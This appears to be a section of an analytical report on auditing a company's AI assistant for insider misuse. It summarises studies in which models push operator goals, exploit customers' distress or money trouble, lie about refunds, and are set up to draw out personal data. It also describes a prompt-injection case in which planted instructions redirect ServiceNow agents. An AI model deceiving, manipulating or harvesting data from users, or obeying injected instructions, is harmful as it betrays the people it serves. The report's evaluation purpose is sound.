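Only the 24 questions on which the versions disagree are informative. If retrieval made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 2 would occur about once in 28,000 tests. The reviewer can therefore be confident that retrieval is affecting the answers.

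This doesn't yet prove manipulation, because a wider search gives the model more text, which alone may add findings to its answers. To separate these effects, the reviewer can remove the multipliers and filters but keep the number of passages at three. If the findings return, the multipliers or filters were keeping them out.

Calder may also have good reasons to exclude a document. An expired plan booklet would make answers worse, and an old inspection may describe problems that the clinic has since fixed. The reviewer should therefore read the excluded passages and ask who decided to leave them out. (Records of each document's origin and approval would help here.)

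An independent corpus can have its own slant, because someone had to select it. Wu and Saxena measure how far the answers move from those given before the attack, so they don't have to define a neutral answer. Calder could do the same if it kept dated copies of the corpus, the index and the settings. The reviewer could then run the Northfield question against last year's copy and this year's, and look for what changed between them. That comparison would miss a multiplier that had been there from the start, so the reviewer would still need the independent corpus to find it.

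## Testing whether a model will act against users for its operator

A harmful line in Calder's system prompt affects members only if the model acts on it. Some models usually follow a business goal even when it conflicts with the customer's interest, and others almost never do. Calder's choice of model therefore partly determines what an insider can achieve by adding one sentence.

To compare models, a reviewer has to separate three things that a model might do for its operator. Take the airline assistant with the hidden goal of promoting a $150 voucher over a $420 refund, and its customer who is short of money:

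- The model *pushes* if it steers her towards the voucher, for example because the voucher arrives sooner.
- It *exploits* if it uses her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher, or as pressure to decide at once.
- It *lies* if it tells her that her ticket doesn't qualify for a refund, although it has already worked out that it does.

Any of these could cost her $270, but they need different tests. To detect a push, the reviewer needs to know what the model would have recommended without the goal. Detecting a lie also requires evidence that the model knew the truth.

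### Making the opposite of the model's advice the goal

Jiang and colleagues tested pushing and exploiting with a procedure they call Goal-Anchored Probing. A reviewer could repeat it as follows:

1. Write an everyday decision with two options, a fictional company and a customer.
2. Find the model's anchor (the option it clearly prefers in 20 neutral runs), drop the scenario if there isn't one, and make the other option the operator's goal.
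3. Write two versions of the customer's message that differ by one sentence. One version discloses a vulnerability ("Money is extremely tight for me right now"). The control states the opposite ("Money is not an issue for me right now").
4. Send both versions under each system prompt, including one with no goal, and collect two replies each time.
5. Have two judge models from different families label every reply for pushing and exploiting. Have people label a sample without knowing which model or system prompt produced it.

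Jiang and colleagues wrote 540 scenarios in 12 domains, including health, insurance and travel. They used four vulnerabilities: distress, lack of money, little knowledge of the subject, and having nobody to talk to.

They also used five system prompts. One gave no goal, and one stated the goal overtly. The other three stated the goal overtly and each added one element: an order to hide the goal and sound neutral, a claim that management and the legal team had approved it, or a score for success with a request to consider the customer's wants and fears.

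Each model gave 80 replies per scenario, two for every combination of the four vulnerabilities, two versions of the message and five system prompts. Across 15 models, 7,745 model-scenario pairs passed the filter in step 2, for a total of 619,600 replies.

### The difference-in-differences formula

A model that exploits customers' disclosures may do so with everyone or mainly with vulnerable people. Jiang and colleagues measure the second pattern, which they call targeting, by comparing two changes. In simplified notation:

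τ = (v₁ − v₀) − (c₁ − c₀)

v is the share of replies that exploit the disclosure when the customer is vulnerable, and c is the same share for the control message. The subscript is 1 if the system prompt contains the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The rates below are invented to show the arithmetic for the voucher.

| Customer's message | Exploits, no goal | Exploits, goal of promoting the voucher | Rise |
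|---|---|---|---|
| Money is extremely tight | 2% | 30% | 28 points |
| Money is not an issue | 1% | 12% | 11 points |

The targeting effect τ is 28 − 11, or 17 percentage points. The control rates are above zero because a model can use almost any disclosure to persuade a customer. It might tell the second customer that she can easily wait to spend a voucher because she has no money worries. Subtracting her row leaves only the extra exploitation that the goal causes when the customer is poor.

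A model with a τ of zero can still act against users. Suppose it promotes the voucher to both customers in 90% of replies, citing only convenience. Its exploit rates and τ are then zero, but most customers still get the worse advice. The reviewer should therefore also report the push rate.

With 100 independent replies for each of the four rates, the 95% interval for τ would run from about 5 to 29 points. But replies to the same scenario tend to resemble each other, so Jiang and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole scenarios.

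### Push rates of 15 models

The table gives the percentage of replies that pushed the operator's goal under each system prompt. The nine open-weight models come from the Mistral, OLMo-2 and Qwen3 families.

| Model | No goal | Overt goal | Hidden goal | "Approved policy" | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open-weight models, pooled | 13.9 | 54.1 | 26.2 | 62.5 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.2 | 66.9 | 28.2 | 80.2 | 80.0 |
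| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.0 | 31.3 | 10.0 | 26.9 | 41.1 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 16.1 | 91.4 | 58.2 | 95.3 | 92.6 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 8.4 | 86.5 | 30.0 | 92.6 | 88.1 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 7.9 | 88.0 | 49.4 | 89.0 | 82.9 |

Without a goal, the open-weight models still recommended the "wrong" option in 13.9% of replies, so the overt goal accounts for about 40 of the 54.1 percentage points. Some of the 13.9% is chance, and some disclosures may have changed which option made sense.

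Fourteen of the 15 models followed the goal. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, whose push rate was at most 2.1% under any system prompt. Across the three GPT models, the push rate fell steeply from older to newer, but Gemini-3.6-Flash followed the overt goal in 88% of replies, so Calder can't assume that a recent model won't follow such a goal.

Telling the models to hide the goal cut the open-weight models' push rate by about half, so an operator that wants to avoid notice may have to accept fewer sales. Claiming official approval raised the push rate for most models, and the claim also appeared in their replies. The three Gemini models told customers in 11% to 29% of replies that the option was company policy or was backed by management or the legal team.

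### Distress and money trouble

When they had an overt goal, 12 of the 15 models exploited distress or lack of money more than the matched control. The table gives τ in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Disclosure | Open-weight models, overt goal | Open-weight models, hidden goal | Open-weight models, incentive | Closed models, overt goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 6.7 (5.2 to 8.2) | 0.4 (−0.7 to 1.6) | 11.6 (9.7 to 13.6) | 8.7 (6.5 to 10.9) |
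| Lack of money | 10.4 (8.3 to 12.4) | 10.2 (8.5 to 11.8) | 15.8 (13.5 to 18.2) | 9.0 (6.4 to 11.7) |
| Little knowledge | −3.4 (−4.5 to −2.3) | −0.7 (−1.6 to 0.2) | −8.4 (−9.7 to −7.1) | −6.8 (−8.1 to −5.4) |
| Nobody to talk to | 0.0 (−1.0 to 1.0) | −2.0 (−2.8 to −1.3) | −0.4 (−1.7 to 0.9) | −0.6 (−2.1 to 0.9) |

These averages conceal large differences between the closed models. Gemini-3.6-Flash had an effect of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for money.

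When the open-weight models had to hide the goal, they stopped targeting distress but targeted lack of money about as much as before. One likely reason is that a cost comparison can still sound neutral. In one example, Gemini-3.6-Flash had a hidden goal of selling a $3,000 package of laser treatments. It gave a customer short of money what looked like a balanced breakdown, then offered financing that would lock in the package price.

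The negative figures for little knowledge mean that models exploited users more when they made the control statement than when they claimed little knowledge. This may be because customers who claim to understand a subject are easy to flatter into skipping a check, but the figures don't establish the reason.

The effect of a user's disclosure depends on what the operator wants. When the goal was a costlier or faster option, disclosing distress raised exploitation by 14.5 points and disclosing a lack of money raised it by 5.7. When the goal was to skip a protective step, lack of money raised it by 12.7 points and distress by 1.7. For example, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite advised a customer who was short of money to stop a 10-day course of antibiotics on day four. At Calder, the closest danger is probably a line that discourages scans or second opinions, because members who worry about cost already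 have a reason to agree.

The exploit labels are less certain than the push labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two judge models agreed at 0.85 on pushing but 0.60 on exploiting. Human annotators also found exploitation harder to label. If judges sometimes mistake sympathy for pressure, they should make some of the same mistakes on the no-goal replies, and the formula subtracts those. It doesn't remove extra mistakes that occur only when the model has a goal.

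### KnownLieBench: checking what the model knows

Jiang and colleagues' procedure doesn't check whether replies are true. If an assistant wrongly tells a customer that she isn't owed a refund, it may have misunderstood the policy rather than lied. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) addresses this problem with a benchmark, KnownLieBench, that tests what the model knows before testing whether it is honest.

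The procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a rule from a law or a published company policy, and write a customer record that entitles the customer to something under it. Write other records that don't.
2. Give the model the policy and the record, and ask what the customer is owed. Tell it that no customer is present and nothing is at stake.
3. Discard the case if the model gets this wrong.
4. Start a conversation in which the same model handles the customer's request. Run it once with a note to follow the policy accurately, once with a private business incentive to withhold what the customer is owed, and once with an explicit instruction to deny it and give a false reason.
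5. Let a simulated customer ask questions and look up the policy, until the model takes a final action such as issuing the refund.
6. Have a judge model compare the conversation with the record. Count a lie only if the judge quotes a false statement that appears in the transcript.

The benchmark covers eight kinds of customer service, including airline refunds, security deposits, health-insurance claims and debt collection, where the incentive is to collect money that the customer doesn't owe. The company should grant the customer's request in 64 of the 112 cases and refuse it in the other 48, which test whether the model and the judge can recognise a justified refusal.

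Each case runs with the three kinds of instruction and three levels of initial customer trust, for a total of 1,008 conversations per model. Running the judge and the simulated customer costs about $12 per model tested, excluding the cost of running the tested model itself, so a company like Calder could afford to repeat the test.

The honest note serves as the control. Under that note, the 16 models with reported control results made false claims at most 2.1% of the time, and they correctly identified at least 89% of owed entitlements in the knowledge check. Ignorance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the lies that appear when the note changes.

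### Lies under an incentive and under instruction

On average, the 18 models lied in 24% to 25% of the owed cases when they had an incentive to lie and in about 69% when they were instructed to. The range below covers the three trust levels for 11 of the models.

| Model | Lies with an incentive | Lies with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0–1.6% | 0–1.6% |
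| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 9–14% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 13–24% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 36–38% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3–5% | 83–84% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 9–16% | 86–88% |
| Grok-4.3 | 22–26% | 83–86% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 36–39% | 84–88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47–50% | 94–98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52–54% | 86–87% |

The 69% average doesn't describe any individual model well, because when instructed to lie, 13 of the 18 models lied in more than 80% of cases and the other five in less than 40%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate of 1.6% is one lie in 64 conversations, so the table doesn't show a meaningful difference between it and GPT-5.5.

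Some models lied often only when instructed to. Gemini-2.5-Flash seldom lied when given an incentive but lied in most cases when told to. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in about half the cases without being told to. An operator could get DeepSeek-V4-Pro to lie by including a line about cutting refund costs in the prompt, which would look much less suspicious in a prompt review than an order to deceive.

The two conditions are harder to separate than their names suggest. In the published refund example, the incentive prompt describes paying cash as a serious failure and instructs the model to avoid it "by any means available". This is strong pressure but not an order to lie, since the model could honestly try to interest the customer in store credit. The explicit instruction also comes with a role to play and sample answers, so the rise from 24% to 69% reflects the combined effect of all three.

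The lie count includes invented fees and deadlines, which the knowledge check doesn't cover. For 15 models, the researchers therefore recounted the lies using only conversations in which the model never mentioned what the customer was owed. The lie rate fell from 21.9% to 14.7% with an incentive and from 63.3% to 52.1% with an instruction. The recount isn't simply a correction of the original, because it also discards conversations in which a model denied the refund and later admitted it was available.

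Calder should write more cases of its own before relying on the benchmark's result for insurance. The benchmark has only eight owed cases for each kind of customer service, so one extra lie at a given trust level raises the lie rate for that kind by 12.5 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the incentive test on three models, the rates for individual kinds of service changed by an average of 9 points.

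After the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on conversations that ended with customers receiving what they were owed, its lie rate under the incentive fell from 51% to 40%. None of their attempts to train it towards the company's preferred outcome clearly raised the rate. However, they trained on a small scale, so a company with more data and computing power might succeed.

### One model can push without lying

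GPT-5.4-mini is the only model that both groups tested. It pushed the operator's goal in 31.3% of replies with an overt goal and 41.1% with an incentive. Its targeting effect for lack of money was −6.7 points with the overt goal, which means the goal raised exploitation less for poor customers than for those without money worries. When Jiang and colleagues told it to sell a $120 seat selection, it advised a customer who was short of money not to buy. In KnownLieBench, it lied in 9% to 14% of cases with an instruction and never with an incentive.

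A company that tested this model only for lies could conclude that the model was safe to give sales targets, while one that tested only for pushing might reject it even though it seldom deceives customers. Results from one shared model show that a low rate of pushing, exploiting or lying doesn't guarantee a low rate of the others, but they can't show how often the three occur together.

Jiang and colleagues did not test any Claude models. The nearest figure for Claude comes from *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, in which researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington tested 23 models as travel assistants. The system prompt favoured sponsored flights costing $1,200 to $1,500 over alternatives at $500 to $699. SoylentNews reports that Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight in 28% of cases, compared with 37% for Gemini 3 Pro, 50% for GPT 5.1 and 83% for Grok-4.1 Fast. Claude never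 disclosed the sponsorship when it recommended the sponsored flight.

View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the study treats the cheapest flight as the best one, although a more expensive airline can be worth the money. This criticism is fair and also affects another result. The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed wealthy and 48.6% of the others, which could reflect exploitation or a reasonable guess about what people can afford. Jiang and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem by comparing each model with its own neutral advice.

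### What a low score leaves open

Both procedures are in English and use simulated customers and decisions with two outcomes. Jiang and colleagues also stop after a single reply, so they can't show what happens when a customer objects. They don't test goals that match the model's own recommendation, so if a model already prefers Calder's costlier plan, their results would not include a line promoting it.

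A more serious gap for Calder is that these measures can miss omissions. A reply that leaves out a member's right to appeal contains no false statement, so KnownLieBench wouldn't count it as a lie, and it may not steer her clearly enough to count as a push. A reviewer should therefore also count the replies that state the fact she needs, as in the test of the appeals line.

Both tests also use fixed instructions, while an insider can rewrite an instruction until it works and might get a higher push rate from GPT-6.1-sol than the 2% measured for one wording. An administrator who chooses the model could also replace a resistant one with one that complies.

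A useful test for Calder would combine these procedures. The reviewer could write 50 decisions that members face, run each model with and without a business goal, and score every reply for pushing, exploiting, lying and leaving out a relevant fact. Trying several wordings of each goal would help show how much the result depends on the prompt.

### Experiments on whether people follow the advice

A bad recommendation causes harm only if the person acts on it. In KnownLieBench, lies worked more often on simulated customers who began with high trust, but the researchers had written that behaviour into the simulation. Experiments with people are needed to show whether real customers respond the same way.

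In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 participants to one of three AI advisers. The neutral adviser tried to help, the second had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and the third had the same kind of objective plus established psychological tactics. Each participant faced three invented scenarios about either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. They rated four options, one good and three harmful, before and after talking to the adviser.

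| Adviser | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful emotional choice | Called the adviser helpful (purchases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 97.5% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 42.3% | 86.8% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 78.9% |

More than a quarter of purchase decisions moved to a harmful option even with the neutral adviser, so the hidden objective accounts for about 33 of the 61.4 points. This gap is uncertain because the preprint's abstract gives different figures for the same comparison, 62.3% and 35.8%, a gap of about 27 points.

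The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a later version in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that, in this version, the hidden objectives multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight. The shift reached 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional decisions. An eightfold increase in odds is a smaller increase in probability. If 10% of people would prefer the inferior option anyway, it raises the share to 47%.

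The tactics made no detectable difference to how many people switched, so an insider may only need to state the goal plainly, without any knowledge of psychology. Participants did notice the tactics somewhat more. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of those whose adviser had the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose adviser had only the hidden objective.

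Nobody in this experiment spent real money, and people might be more careful with their own. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) asked participants to make real commitments. The Google DeepMind researchers ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and rated it again. They then decided whether to support their view in principle and with money.

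Some participants exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal. In one version, its system prompt included instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other, it had the goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive or invent information. A control group read information cards instead.

Akbulut and colleagues found that the model could change beliefs and behaviour, and that the effects differed between subjects and between countries. The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to slanted information. A comparison with balanced information might show a larger effect. The measure also counts people persuaded by a sound argument, so it doesn't isolate manipulation.

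They found that the frequency of manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict how far people changed their minds. So if Model A exploits customers in 30% of replies and Model B in 15%, Calder can't conclude that A does twice the harm, or even that it does more. Tests of replies can show that a model will act against users, but measuring the harm requires studying users like Calder's members.

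### Expertise and honest arguments

Professional knowledge may not protect people much. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) had 225 physicians use the same model under two sets of instructions, one steering them towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones. The cases came from neurocritical care, the physicians' own field.

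With the helpful instructions, 2% of the physicians' decisions were harmful, compared with 49% with the harmful instructions, and more experienced physicians weren't clearly safer. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision using the assistant with harmful instructions, 141 reported nothing unusual about the assistant. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering. The study is a preprint from October 2026. It used past cases, so no patient was at risk, and the physicians couldn't examine a patient or ask a colleague, but the 47-point difference is still too large to dismiss.

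An assistant can steer a user's decision without recommending anything harmful. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference an AI agent that helped them analyse data. For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The specialists followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments as their own reasons, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

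Both options were reasonable here, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. The danger arises when an operator has the agent favour whichever option suits the operator. Calder could have its assistant argue honestly for the plan that earns Calder more, and a test for lies wouldn't detect it. Satisfaction surveys probably wouldn't either, since people in these experiments often described an adviser that steered them as helpful and remembered its arguments as their own.

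## Assessing how a chatbot can be configured to extract sensitive information

A chatbot that people trust for advice can also ask them for information. Suppose a member asks Calder's assistant whether her plan covers an MRI. The assistant needs only her plan and the treatment to answer, but one line in the system prompt could make it also ask for her employer, her income and her partner's name during a friendly conversation.

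Configuring a chatbot to extract sensitive information from users is elicitation, which means getting them to disclose what they would not otherwise have typed. An insider may instead read logs of what users have already typed, or use a document or setting to make an assistant return other people's confidential files. Each of these three aims needs a different kind of access.

| Aim | What the insider needs | Who has it at Calder | What the victim could notice |
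|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Authority over the system prompt, and a way to collect the answers | Product manager, administrators, chat supplier | The questions, but not the reason for them |
| Reading logs | Permission to open stored conversations | Administrators, some employees, the supplier, perhaps the model developer | Nothing |
| Reaching other people's files | Control over the account the assistant searches with, or a place to put text that it will read | Administrators, employees and document contributors | Usually nothing, because the files' owner isn't in the conversation |

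Controlling the prompt isn't enough to obtain sensitive information from members. If the product manager can't open the logs, he never sees their answers unless the chatbot also has a tool that sends data elsewhere.

An outsider usually tries to extract secrets from the chatbot itself, such as those in its system prompt. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) studied this attack as a capture-the-flag contest. Keeping passwords out of the prompt helps against it, but does not protect members from a chatbot that an insider has configured to question them. *Position* (2025) argues that privacy research has focused too narrowly on what models memorise in training, and treats users' conversations and retrieved documents as separate sources of risk.

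### Zhan and colleagues' experiment

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots' ability to elicit personal information from 502 people. They built 12 chatbots by combining four system prompts with three models (a larger and a smaller Llama 3, and Mistral 7B). The models refused plain requests to collect personal information, but the researchers overcame the refusals.

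The four prompts produced these chatbots:

- The benign chatbot used the default prompt.
- The direct chatbot asked openly for personal information in every exchange.
- The user-benefits chatbot dealt with the user's request first and then asked.
- The reciprocal chatbot also dealt with the request and asked, but it added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality.

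The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one chatbot, with 40 to 45 people per chatbot, and let participants choose the topic. Participants knew only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot, and learned the study's full purpose afterwards.

To measure disclosure, a program called NuExtract searched each conversation for 103 categories of personal information, from names and hobbies to credit card numbers. The score was the number of items it found. One researcher also coded 60 conversations by hand, and the results closely matched the program's (0.82 out of 1).

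The benign chatbots collected almost no personal information, and the chatbots given each of the three malicious prompts collected significantly more. The direct and user-benefits chatbots collected similar amounts, both more than the reciprocal ones. This similarity may be because the direct chatbots often behaved like the user-benefits ones. In about 54% of cases, they dealt with the user's request before asking anything, without being told to. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country. They disclosed health conditions and income less often, either because they were more careful or because the chatbots asked about these less.

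The larger Llama model collected the most information, often by asking several questions at once. Mistral 7B tended to ask for information in the first two or three exchanges and then only answer the user's questions.

An ordinary form collected much less than the chatbots did. The researchers used it to offer 50 other people a more personal experience with a chatbot in return for optional details, and only 12 (24%) disclosed anything. With the larger Llama model, 39 of 40 people (97.5%) disclosed something to the user-benefits chatbot and 40 of 43 (93%) to the reciprocal one.

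These were the two most successful malicious chatbots, so the comparison favours conversation. The form also had a button for continuing without giving any data, while mentioning a hobby in a chat counts as disclosure. Still, the benign chatbots collected almost nothing in open conversation, so chatting alone can't explain a gap this wide. The paper also compares the 6% of people who completed the whole form with the 84% to 88% of questions that chatbot users answered. This comparison is weaker because it sets a share of people against a share of questions.

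### Why the empathetic chatbot may be more useful to an insider

Zhan and colleagues call social strategies such as reciprocity the most effective, although their reciprocal chatbots collected fewer items than the direct and user-benefits ones. The claim makes sense only if "effective" includes how risky users found the conversation and whether they answered truthfully.

| Chatbot | Items disclosed | Perceived privacy risk | Verified cases of false data |
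|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Almost none | Low | 3 (7.5%) |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefits | High | 16 (40%) |
| User-benefits | Most, level with direct | High | 17 (42.5%) |
| Reciprocal | More than benign, fewer than the others | Lowest of the malicious chatbots | 4 (10%) |

Participants felt that the direct and user-benefits chatbots asked for too much information, and for details that had little to do with the conversation. They expressed discomfort in 33.6% of conversations with direct chatbots and 19% of those with user-benefits chatbots. Ratings of trust, and of whether the questions were relevant and justified, did not differ significantly between the reciprocal and benign chatbots. However, a few participants found the reciprocal chatbots' stories inauthentic, and one asked the chatbot why it needed the information when it was "just an AI".

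The figures for false data come from a check on participants' own reports. The researchers sampled 70 people who said they had given false data and compared their conversations with the records of Prolific, the site that recruited them. They could check 41, of whom 40 had given false data. They also sampled 70 people who said they had given real data, could check 20, and found that 17 had.

The 40 cases show which chatbots people lied to, but not what share of each chatbot's users lied. The researchers could verify a lie only if the person had stated a checkable detail. This happened less often with the benign chatbots, so their three cases are weak evidence of how honest those users were. The difference between the direct and user-benefits chatbots, with 16 or 17 cases each, and the reciprocal chatbots, with four, is more informative because the reciprocal chatbots asked for personal data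 about as often as the other malicious ones. In the full study, participants also reported giving more false data to the direct and user-benefits chatbots.

The totals include false items, so they can't show which chatbot collected the most accurate information. In an invented example, a direct chatbot collects 10 items per person, 40% of them false, and a reciprocal one collects seven, 10% of them false. The direct chatbot then collects 6.0 true items per person and the reciprocal one 6.3. The smaller total could therefore be more useful, especially as the insider can't tell which items are false. A chatbot that makes nobody uncomfortable can also run for longer before someone complains.

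### Newer evidence on elicitation

The three models date from 2024 or slightly earlier. Their replies to the same test prompts were similar to GPT-4o's, but no participant talked to GPT-4o.

In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write the chatbots' replies. They recruited 84 people in China, each of whom held nine conversations about study, work and daily life. Every chatbot had a hidden goal of collecting personal information without the user noticing. The baseline chatbot used no particular strategy, while the others used techniques such as moving gradually from harmless to sensitive topics, or making a false statement about the user so that the user would correct it.

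When the chatbots sought one kind of information, such as finances or health, the baseline obtained at least one item of that kind in 32.7% of conversations. Fixed strategies did so in 46% to 63%, and a version that switched strategies based on the user's replies in 73.3%. The paper's headline figure, a 205% increase, is less reliable because it uses a different baseline, 20.2%, for what seems to be the same measure.

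Again, the strategy that collected the most items was not the most useful. Appealing to what other people do collected 3.7 items per conversation, but only 0.3 of the targeted kind. The version that switched strategies collected 3.2 items, including 1.0 of the targeted kind.

The experiment extends Zhan and colleagues' result but doesn't replicate it, because every chatbot in it had a hidden goal. It took place in November 2024, and neither experiment shows how models released in 2025 or 2026 respond to such instructions, so Calder would have to test the model it rents.

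In the summer of 2025, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 people in the United States who had at some point found a chatbot empathetic (*How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, 2026). Most didn't believe that a chatbot could share their feelings or care about them, but they said that its detailed understanding and useful help led them to share more sensitive information than they otherwise would have. A notice reminding members that they are talking to a machine would therefore probably do little to prevent elicitation.

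There is little evidence from chatbots in public use. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) examined 10,000 custom chatbots in OpenAI's store and found eight that collected personal data they didn't need for their task, such as email addresses. The researchers looked at the chatbots' instructions and their connections to outside services. This method would detect a written instruction to request an email address more easily than a tendency to ask about a user's family. Zhan and colleagues warn that a builder could use a connection to an outside service to receive whatever the chatbot gets users to disclose.

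### Log access

An insider who reads logs doesn't have to change the assistant to extract sensitive information. A review of the prompt, retrieval data and settings would find nothing wrong, and the user would have had an ordinary conversation.

Many companies keep this material. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers' policies explicitly include chat transcripts, the model's outputs and users' feedback in the personal data they collect. Some providers also reserve the right to use everything users submit to develop and improve their models, according to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025). Calder has to ask which employees of its supplier or model developer can open a member's conversation, because such policies establish only what the company may do.

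Someone who reads the logs can learn more than members meant to disclose. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) describes how clues accumulate over a conversation until a reader can infer facts the user never stated. For example, a member who mentions night shifts, a ward and the bus she takes home has nearly identified the hospital where she works. An insider could have a language model look for such clues in thousands of conversations. The operator could also use a disclosed weakness to push its own goal, as the chatbots did in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

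Investigators need complete logs, but those logs also collect members' disclosures and any confidential passages the search retrieved in one place. Calder could keep complete logs for a short period and restrict access to investigators, while the staff who improve the assistant use copies without names and contact details.

### Assistants with more access than their users

Suppose Calder connects its assistant to claims records through an account that can read every member's file. When a member logs in, the assistant searches with that account's permissions rather than hers. If only a line in the system prompt restricts the search to her own file, an insider can delete that line, and even if it stays, the model may not always follow it. If the search runs with her permissions instead, other members' records never reach the model.

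Workplace assistants can also expose information to people who aren't authorized to see it. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building these assistants, the person who makes an agent can connect it to another service with their own credentials. Microsoft warns that the agent then uses those credentials for everyone who talks to it, which could lead to oversharing. If a payroll manager connected an agent to the salary files this way, colleagues could ask it about salaries they have no permission to look up.

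The maker may have an innocent reason for letting others use their access through a chatbot. Duffy (2026) asked on a Microsoft forum how his team, who had no accounts in ServiceNow (software for managing requests and records within companies), could get its data through his read-only access. His agent had been asking colleagues to log in themselves, whereas TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* reports that tools use the creator's credentials by default. Calder should therefore check the setting on each tool instead of relying on a default.

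Administrators have been able to block makers' credentials since September 2025, but the block is off by default, according to the notice reproduced in HANDS ON tek's *Microsoft Copilot Studio*. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) listed a feature "in development" that would stop people from sharing agents that depend on these credentials.

A chatbot's maker can only give away access that they already have. An employee who wants files they can't open needs someone with more access to run the search for them. AppOmni, a security company, showed how this could happen in ServiceNow, where agents normally run with the permissions of whoever starts the conversation. An employee with few permissions puts instructions in a record. When an administrator asks an agent about that record, the instructions can redirect the agent, which can then use other agents to act with the administrator's permissions.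 Running every search with the user's own permissions doesn't prevent this, because the user here is the administrator.

ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk (The Hacker News, 2025). Companies that use these agents therefore have to review the configuration themselves.

Underhill's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (2026) describes a fault in early 2026 that let Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential, although companies had set rules to prevent this. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that the error affected the drafts and sent folders, and that customers first raised it on January 21, about two weeks before Microsoft's advisory. According to DIGIT, Microsoft said that the fault "did not provide anyone access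 to information they weren't already authorised to see". If so, Copilot bypassed the labels but not users' access permissions, which makes the fault less serious than it first sounds. A company that had relied on labels to make up for overly broad permissions would have been more exposed.

An assistant with the right permissions can still send information to the wrong person. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave nine models simulated office tasks, such as reporting to a manager or writing to an outside company. In the standard version of each task, the model could find four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that the recipient shouldn't see. Models disclosed at least one sensitive piece in between 15.8% of tasks (DeepSeek-R1) and 50.9% (Grok-3). DeepSeek-R1 also passed on only 53% of the information that recipients needed, so its low rate may be partly because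 it shared less overall. GPT-5 passed on 93% and disclosed something sensitive in 27.8% of tasks. Newer models may do better, but blocking an assistant from retrieving a file prevents it from disclosing that file whichever model it uses.

### Checking data requests, logs and permissions

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) defines two data protection principles that the reviewer can apply to a chatbot's data requests: collect only the data that a specific purpose requires, and use it only for that purpose. The reviewer lists what the assistant needs for each task, then plays an invented member in conversations of at least six exchanges, since requests may appear only at the start or only after some friendly talk. The reviewer counts every request for something not on the list and every wrong guess about the member that invites her to correct it. The reviewer can then repeat the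 conversations without a suspicious line in the prompt to see whether that line is responsible.

Counting a chatbot's requests for personal data is more reliable than asking users whether anything felt wrong. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the reciprocal chatbots seemed almost as harmless to users as the benign ones, but they asked for personal data about as often as the direct chatbots. In about 85% of conversations, the benign chatbots rarely asked for it.

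The number of conversations tested also matters. If 50 conversations contain no unnecessary request, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. If 300 contain none, the upper limit is about 1%, which at Calder's 10,000 conversations a day could mean unnecessary requests to 100 members a day.

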